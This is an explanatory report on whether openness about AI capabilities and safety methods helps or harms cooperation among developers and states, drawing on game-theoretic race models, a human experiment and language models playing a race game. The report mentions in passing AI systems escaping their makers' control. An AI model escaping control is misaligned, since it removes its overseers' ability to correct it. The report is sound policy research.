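# Transparency and trust among AI developers and states: does openness about safety work help or hurt cooperation?

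## What is openness about AI work, and why might it affect cooperation?

A few companies and states build, or hope to build, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They compete for customers, researchers and prestige, and the states also compete for military strength. They share an interest in avoiding outcomes such as a serious accident, criminal misuse of a powerful system, or a system that escapes its makers' control. Openness about AI work means making information about it available to others. A company can do this by publishing a research paper, releasing a model's code, letting an outside body test a system before launch, or reporting an accident to a regulator. A government can do it by telling another government what its laboratories are building.

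Disclosures about AI work could help rivals cooperate, because a rival who can see that the other side is being careful has less reason to cut corners. They could also do harm by showing a rival how to catch up. The effect depends largely on what the information is about.

### Kinds of information

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Capabilities are what a developer's systems can do. A safety technique makes a system less likely to cause harm, or tests whether it will. A developer can be more or less open about each of these, and no company comes near the maximum, which Bostrom imagines as webcams and microphones running all day in the laboratory so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

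He finds openness about science and source code the hardest to judge. In the near term he thinks releasing them is good, since it spreads useful tools at almost no cost. But he worries about the final period before someone builds AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose that making the system controllable takes six months of extra work once everything else functions. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a week's lead could do it only by letting someone less careful take the lead. A safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

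But he also sees a benefit in letting outsiders examine the work. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because capability is constantly tested in practice, so outsiders plausibly improve safety work more than they improve performance. He reaches his verdict on each kind of information by weighing these two effects.

| What the developer discloses | Verdict | Main reason |
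|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good early, risky late | Spreads benefits now, but may later remove the leader's room to slow down |
| Data | Much the same as code | Privacy is an extra concern, and many data sets suit only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can contribute work and an independent view |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but a race may intensify |
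| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects whose aims many people share |

Bostrom calls all this tentative, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. He was also judging small increases in openness from an already high level, since in 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. His conclusions also depend heavily on the proviso about safety techniques, and a developer may find it hard to explain how it made a system safe without explaining how the system works.

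A coarser division into technical and strategic information is often enough. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, counts papers, data and code as technical, and goals, forecasts and the make-up of ethics boards as strategic. Roughly, technical information changes what the recipient can do, and strategic information changes what the recipient expects. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, she suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines a system's goals while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. That disclosure would be technical, but its main use would be to let the public check the developer's aims.

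### Audience and timing

The same document has different uses for the public, a regulator, a rival and an external evaluator (a person or organization outside the developer that tests its systems or examines its safety practice). According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), publishing information that competitors already have does little commercial harm. Sensitive commercial information can go to a government that keeps it secure, and details of a particular vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it.

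Developers already disclose different amounts to different audiences. In the version of its safety policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, Anthropic promised to publish key information without sensitive details and to give ordinary staff redacted summaries. The board was to receive the full capability report behind any decision to deploy a model.

Openness can still cause problems when the audience is narrow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) deals with models that a company uses in-house, including for AI research. It acknowledges that openness about such research could intensify a race, but rates the risk as minimal because regulators and third parties would gain better oversight. This reasoning seems too quick, because better oversight is a benefit to weigh against the risk and doesn't make the risk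 smaller. A stronger reason to think the risk is small is that rivals learn little from a confidential report to a regulator, though this doesn't apply to anything the company also publishes.

People also disagree about openness for political reasons. Bostrom notes that technocrats may prefer to inform only a small expert audience because they fear that wide public debate would produce more argument than understanding. Believers in direct democracy answer that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, chief executives and officials.

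A developer could be open while advanced AI is distant and close up as it approaches, since most of what it publishes early would have spread anyway. Bostrom raises two problems with this plan. A developer that keeps the option of closing later cannot use its present openness as a credible promise to share the eventual benefits. Closing may also prove harder than opening, in which case starting closed preserves more choice. Reddel (2020), in *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, takes the second problem furthest and recommends minimal openness about science, code and data to avoid getting stuck in a fully open regime. That work is a bachelor's thesis based on a stylised model, so it deserves little weight beyond showing where the reasoning can lead.

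### Races and collective action

A race is a contest in which finishing first brings the largest reward and caution slows competitors down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why AI development might become a race. They define responsible development to include testing a system, studying its likely social effects, delaying its release if necessary and sometimes abandoning it. These steps take time and money that a company could have spent on developing its system faster.

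Suppose one company cuts its safety work. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. If they all cut, they end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, in which every party would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Cooperating here means keeping safety work at some acceptable level. Companies can still compete on everything else.

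Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and wary customers, which have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules.

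They acknowledge that they assume a lot. Being first may not be worth much, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think late movers often do better. The competition may also have no end, with developers continually working to stay ahead. They present the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

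Within those cases, they pick out five things that make cooperation more likely:

- each side is more confident that the other will cooperate (high trust);
- mutual cooperation is worth more (shared upside);
- a side that cooperates alone loses less (low exposure);
- a side that exploits the other's cooperation gains less (low advantage);
- mutual defection is worse for everyone (shared downside).

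The first is a probability and the other four are payoffs. Trust here means the probability one side assigns to the other continuing to cooperate even when it could gain by defecting. Two governments that detest each other can still trust each other a great deal in this sense.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers must each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same ones.

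| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, because it yields 4 when the rival restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing yields 3 when the rival restrains and 1 otherwise, so it is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average. Restraint is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, which simplifies to p > 1/2.

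So a developer that puts the chance of the rival's restraint at 0.4 should race (1.8 against 1.6), and one that puts it at 0.6 should hold back (2.4 against 2.2), even though the payoffs are the same in both cases. Game theorists call this an assurance game, stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects restraint from the other. The game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Both sides prefer the first, but doubt alone can lead them to the second. Honest and believable information about what each side is doing could prevent this.

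If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, restraint is still worth 4p, but racing is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance alone cannot produce restraint here, because even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each.

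Changing the payoffs would help. If a regulator imposed a penalty of 2 on any developer that raced, whatever its rival did, racing would yield 3 against a restrained rival and −1 against a racing one, so restraint would always be the better choice. The regulator would need to know who was racing.

Askell and colleagues point out that repeated interaction also helps, because rivals can punish a defection later. This lowers the gain from defecting and can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like an assurance game. But rivals can't punish a defection they never notice, so cooperation still depends on some openness about conduct.

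### Which game are the rivals playing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assurance game is the right model for a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing claim, then a race towards it invites a pre-emptive attack. Losing control of the system would also threaten the state that built it. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to trying to win.

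In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will show restraint exceeds one in nine, so even quite imperfect inspection would give enough assurance. But they chose the 10 and the 2 to express the conclusion that a race is very dangerous. Someone who thinks the winner would probably keep control of its system and benefit greatly from it will choose different numbers, and may get a prisoner's dilemma.

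*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify when states would race and when they would pause. In its model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Under its formulas, two equally capable states both race if that multiple is below about 1.6, assuming the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, where whether they race depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the assurance range drops to roughly 0.8 to 5.9.

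When one state is ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, reassuring the laggard that the leader has paused would not help.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed 15% and on the assumption that each state makes a single, all-or-nothing choice. The general point that a state's beliefs about the danger and the prize determine whether reassurance can have any effect seems more reliable.

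### Beliefs, incentives and abilities

In terms of the payoff table, information can change three things: beliefs, above all the probability p; incentives, which are the payoffs themselves; and abilities, meaning what each side can build, how quickly and how safely.

Treaty inspections affect cooperation almost entirely by changing how likely each side thinks the other is to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman observe that inspections let each side see that the other is complying without changing the payoffs, whereas a binding commitment changes what a side gains by defecting. Some statements give a rival little reason to change its expectations, such as a promise that a developer would make just as readily if it intended to race. When information does change expectations, the effect can reinforce itself. Askell and colleagues describe spirals in which a visible increase in one side's trust gives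 the other reason to trust more, and others in which one side's suspicion makes the other more suspicious. They conclude that cooperation needs some openness but rarely full openness, and suggest that rivals increase it step by step, so that neither has much to gain from defecting at any one stage.

Source code and technical methods mostly affect abilities, and through them incentives, since a rival that has nearly caught up gains more from a final sprint. A single disclosure can easily have several of these effects at once, and some may encourage cooperation while others discourage it. Suppose two developers in the first game above each hold back because they put the probability of the other's restraint at 0.6. One publishes a full account of its safety testing, and its rival's estimate rises to 0.8. But the account also contains enough engineering detail to bring the rival within reach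 of the lead, which raises the rival's payoff for racing against a restrained opponent from 3 to 4.5. The rival's expected payoff is now 3.2 for restraint and 3.8 for racing, so it races even though it trusts the publisher more than before.

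## Does knowing how far rivals have got make a race more dangerous?

Capability information, or knowledge of how advanced a rival's systems are, gives a developer no technical help, so it affects a race only through expectations. A developer that believes its rival is close may be less cautious for fear of losing, and one that believes it is far ahead may feel less pressure to hurry. Researchers have written several formal models of this, and two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, report how people and language models played a simple race game. The formal models reach different conclusions about whether the information does harm, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about how much a race depends on luck and whether competitors can respond to what they learn.

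### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave this debate its starting point, and a journal version followed in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each must decide how much safety to give up for speed. Four quantities describe the race:

- capability (c), a team's skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely;
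- safety (s), which the team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety;
- enmity (e), how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster);
- the weight of skill (µ), which is how far capabilities can differ, compared with the single point that a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

When µ is 4, skill usually decides the race. When µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a much more skilful one.

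A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a less skilful team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

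Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The formulas below are for two teams.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so both teams choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so the extra chance of winning is worth es × ε/µ. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and its system is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/2e, so the teams choose that level, or full safety if µ/2e exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/2e, or zero at full safety.

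In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Each settles on a safety level of x/(1 + e), again with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take larger risks. The stronger team still always wins, so the danger depends on that team's capability. The risk is 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)) while µ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3µ²) above that.

In the third case everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose team A leads team B by ∆ and chooses safety s. B can win only by cutting its own safety below s − ∆, so winning gives it at most s − ∆, whereas letting A win gives it (1 − e)s. B will not try to overtake if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true when s is no more than ∆/e. A therefore chooses ∆/e, the highest safety level that gives B no reason to overtake. With enmity at its maximum (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and runs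 a 70% chance of disaster. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 1 − µ/(3e) when µ is below e, and 1 − µ/(3e) + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) when µ is above e.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
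| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from true information.

### Why ignorance is safer in this model

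A team that doesn't know how strong it or its rivals are thinks it has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, and cutting would make that win more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose anyway, so it has less reason to protect the safety of a win and cuts a lot. Strong teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, which brings all the teams' scores closer together. A small cut in safety then moves a team past more rivals than it would if scores were more spread out, so every team is more tempted to cut.

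When capabilities are public, even a very strong team will take risks if the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too. As skill becomes more important, it quickly becomes unlikely that all the teams are weak, but a close race between the top two remains fairly common. This is why doubling µ from 2 to 4 at maximum enmity cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public.

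The headline result, that information makes a race more dangerous, depends heavily on the column in which teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues defended that case in 2013 on the grounds that researchers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI was to build. That seems a poor description of a company that tests its own models every week. Such a company is deciding whether to show rivals what it already knows about itself, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns, where the results are mixed. At maximum enmity, disclosure makes no difference up to µ = 1 and raises the risk above that. At an enmity of 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk until µ reaches about 1.7. A leader whose rival only mildly minds losing needs a lead of just 0.5 to be completely safe, but it can use that lead only if both sides know about it.

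Armstrong and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion. They would encourage teams to share more when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, and to keep their knowledge secret when either is high. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which the model leaves out.

Other features of a race may matter more than what the competitors know. Lowering enmity reduces the risk in all three cases. Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing or know everything, but in the private case it can lower the risk once skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. In the model,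 splitting the same resources among more firms moves them towards speed and makes a disaster more likely once someone succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off. These pressures come from the number of firms and their resources, so a developer would not remove them by keeping its progress secret.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the same capabilities, safety choices and payoffs for a race between two states, but let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

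exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m measures decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 1 a state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time, and at m = 10 it wins more than 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

This changes how close rivals behave. In the earlier model, two states that know they are exactly level, with enmity at its maximum, would take no precautions. Here, if both start from full safety, a state that trims its safety by ε still loses ε/2 but raises its chance of winning by only εm/4, so the cut is worth making only if m is greater than 2. Above 2, the formula implies that both states settle on a safety level of 2/m. At m = 4 they take half of the possible precautions, and at m = 10 they take a fifth.

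Disclosure therefore leads rivals who find out that they are far apart to compete less, and rivals who find out that they are close to cut their precautions to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). When m is low, Emery-Xu and colleagues find the race perfectly safe whatever the states know. As m rises, the danger appears first and most strongly when each state knows only its own capability, so disclosure helps. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous condition only in highly decisive races.

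| | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Any number of teams | Two states |
| Who wins | The highest score, for certain | Either side, with odds that depend on the gap and on m |
| Whose safety matters | The winner's | The winner's at first, then both in an extension |
| Public compared with private knowledge | Safer if enmity and µ are low, otherwise equal or worse | Safer, except in highly decisive races |

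In the extension, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Weaker states then take more care, because their precautions matter even if they lose. But each state also benefits less from its own caution and relies more on the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous overall.

They think their version fits the behaviour of AI companies better, since leading laboratories have regularly published capability results while still investing a lot in safety. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory can invest heavily in safety and still invest less than it would have if its rivals' progress had been secret, and nobody can observe how much it would have invested then. The mathematical point is more persuasive. The earlier result relies on a tiny lead being enough to win, and few real contests to invent something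 work like that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest, as a rough guide, that decisiveness (m) is low when inventors must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. If this is right, the case for disclosure weakens as a technology matures. They recommend public knowledge of capabilities mainly for the early, uncertain stages, and warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

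### Mistaken beliefs, and learning that one is behind

The usual historical argument for disclosure is that states may rush because they misjudge a rival's progress. The United States built the atomic bomb in a hurry partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. They add that Edward Teller, one of the physicists on the project, had privately urged the government to delay so that the team could check whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

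Neither model quite covers this case. Competitors in the models may not know a rival's capability, but they know the true range it is drawn from, so their expectations are right on average. American officials, however, had an exaggerated fear of a particular enemy. Where such fears are common, disclosure should do more good than the models suggest. It should do more harm than they suggest where a leader feels more secure than it should and would speed up if it learned the truth.

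A state that learns it is behind could give up, or it could gamble by deploying a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states take that gamble. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high and less dangerous when it is low. Announcing a large lead could therefore reassure or provoke a rival, depending on how hostile the two are.

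### Watching a rival over time

In the analysis so far, each competitor chooses once and cannot adjust afterwards. Real developers can change their pace when they see what others are doing. They can therefore also use capability information to tell whether a rival is holding back, by tracking its progress from month to month.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current research and institutions can handle, rises by itself at a fixed speed g, less than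 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold does. If the danger is low enough, only racing is stable. In a middle range, either can be stable. If the danger is high, pacing is stable but universal racing is not, because a leader would gain by pausing even if its rival never did. In this setting, firms that know they are level at the safety threshold can hold back together, whereas the level teams in the 2013 model dropped every precaution.

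Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm can see its rival's capability only when the rival deploys a system, after a delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can notice. The rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead, so a longer delay strengthens the incentive to cheat.

The following example applies their formula to their illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and assumes that the risk of disaster jumps to a constant rate as soon as anyone crosses the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing however open they are. At 0.6 they can sustain it only if the delay is shorter than about 0.09 units of time. At 0.9 they can tolerate a delay of about 0.61, and at 1 or above they can tolerate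 any delay. The exact numbers mean little, but the example shows that openness about internal progress matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms race anyway when they think the danger is small and hold back anyway when they think it is very large.

In the middle range, quick disclosure makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing by both firms remains an equilibrium in this version however long or short the delay is, because a firm that slows down alone leaves the danger in place while its rival pushes ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company could track unreleased systems, which would shorten the delay.

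This new working paper makes strong simplifying assumptions. In its model, safety improves regardless of what the firms do, so neither can spend more on it. Both firms also know exactly how dangerous it is to cross the threshold. Developers who disagree about that danger could fail to agree on a common pace even if they could observe each other perfectly. But the mechanism seems more realistic than a single irreversible choice, and it suggests that regular reports are more useful than a single announcement. Regular reports can show that neither side is trying to pull ahead, whereas an announcement that a rival has nearly caught up gives a developer a reason to hurry.

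### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Almost half were from South Africa.

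Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more units of the game's currency in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

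A winner or tied winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum therefore had a 30% chance of losing those earnings. Only this maximum differed between the three treatments.

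Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected a 90% maximum to make people more careful than a 60% one, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how they would race, but found no clear relationship. In the 10% treatment, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in either of the other groups.

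The claim in the title comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74. A player who chose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's first move.

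The pattern also depends on the previous round. When a player has just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate reverses, and being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were no more careful than players who were behind. The data therefore don't fully support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

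Even a solid effect would have been hard to interpret, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra 1.4 units each time without risk, so that choice might not reflect a fear of falling behind. A real company that is losing a race can still cause an accident, which could hurt the company and many other people.

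Players responded more clearly to their rival's last move. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two were about level, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect reckless pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

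Every player in the experiment saw both companies' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Because this never varied, the experiment can't show whether hiding a rival's progress would have made players more cautious. It also can't separate the effect of knowing a rival's position from the effect of knowing its conduct, since each player's progress follows directly from its moves. If people do copy what they see, caution could spread as well as recklessness.

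### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this isn't an independent test. The team compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each of which played the two-company race 60 times, with the records of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves did not match the human ones. Each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people varied from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe.

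Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five companies, using the two OpenAI models. With no instruction about personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which looks like an effect of falling behind. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% and 86% of the time, so position hardly mattered. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to play a company whose executive liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often as leader (63%) than in last place (50%). They suspect this reversal occurred because companies that often choose Unsafe move faster, so the leaders are disproportionately companies that were reckless to begin with.

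That difficulty applies to any study that observes who is ahead instead of assigning the lead. Experimenters could avoid it by assigning head starts at random, but neither team did.

The instructions affected the models' choices much more than the state of the race did. Changing the assigned personality from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How well the models understood the game is also unclear. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time.

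As in the human experiment, every player in every treatment saw the full state of the race before each move. The results are a useful warning to anyone who wants to forecast a race by having language models play the companies, since changing the model or personality could produce almost any answer. They are very weak evidence of how the people who run AI companies would react to news of a rival's progress.

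### How much applies to real developers

Developers know their own systems fairly well and can try out whatever their rivals have released. They mainly lack knowledge of their rivals' unreleased systems. The realistic choice is therefore between private and public knowledge of recent internal progress, so the benefits of complete ignorance in the 2013 model have little relevance.

That choice depends a lot on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured for AI. Companies now improve their systems largely by refining and enlarging earlier ones, which suggests a fairly decisive race according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' guide. On the other hand, a small lead can settle a race only if there is a finish line, and Askell and colleagues pointed out that competition in AI may not have one. A developer's beliefs matter as much as the facts. Managers who think a few weeks' advantage will decide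 everything will react to a close rival as the teams in the 2013 model do, even if they are wrong.

The one-shot models also assume that safety is a single quantity that reduces speed one for one and that a team can cut to zero. In practice, some precautions take little time, and laws or customers may require others. If no developer can go below a certain standard, news that a rival is close can only lead developers to cut precautions that go beyond it. Disclosure should therefore be less dangerous in a well-regulated industry, though it may also be less necessary there.

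In all of the models, developers disclose their capabilities truthfully. A real developer might exaggerate its lead to discourage competitors or a rival's investors, or understate it to avoid scrutiny. In a close race, an exaggerated claim could lead rivals to cut precautions to match progress that nobody has made. Developers could base the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe on such reports only if they trusted them.

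On balance, the theory supports sharing regular, believable information about internal progress more than it supports general secrecy or occasional announcements of a breakthrough. This holds only if developers see a serious shared danger and can slow down again when they see others doing so. If they are nearly level, hostile and convinced that the next small step will decide who wins, more precise information about each other's position could well make the race more dangerous.

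The experiments have barely tested this, though a first test would be cheap. Researchers could run the same game with many pairs of players, showing players in half the pairs their rival's progress and the rest only their own. They would also need to make a setback hurt both players, since the models are about a shared danger, and to vary how reliably a small lead wins the prize. Online participants playing for a few pounds are very different from executives or heads of government, but the test would at least vary the information whose effect is in dispute.

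## Does giving rivals one's safety methods reduce the danger?

Bostrom considers openness about safety methods plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations, which makes it one of the least controversial kinds of openness. The main doubt is that a rival may use the extra safety to justify developing AI faster.

### The case for sharing

Suppose two developers each run a 10% risk of causing a disaster that would ruin both of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. One developer then invents a method that halves its own risk to 5%, which brings the total down to 14.5%. If it shares the method and its rival's risk also halves, the total falls to 9.75%. Sharing the method therefore reduces the inventor's danger by 4.75 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.5 points it gained by using the method alone.

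A free safety method also reduces the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up in order to be safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A competitor that can get the same safety for less money has some left over.

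Safety methods that let a cautious developer fall less far behind can also make cooperation easier. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1/2. Suppose such a method raises the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5. Holding back is then the better choice once the chance that the rival will do so exceeds 1/3.

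All of this assumes that the rival carries on as before, only more safely. It could instead spend the savings on performance.

### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes each risky act less dangerous. A driver who feels protected by a seat belt may drive a little faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this effect in AI in a working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the paper's model into a web app, introduces the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* with a hypothetical case. Researchers discover a fairly cheap way to make many AI systems safer, and every company learns about it. The group then asks why the systems that companies deploy some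 years later are as risky as before.

In the model, each level of safety has a maximum level of performance, so a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and earn more if it avoids a disaster. A new safety method lets companies be safer at their current performance. It also makes higher performance less dangerous than before, so companies may raise performance to beat their rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

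Modeling Cooperation points out that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of a safety measure, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. It expects new technologies such as AI to be more vulnerable to risk compensation because of competition, harm that falls partly on outsiders, and a possible absence of regulation.

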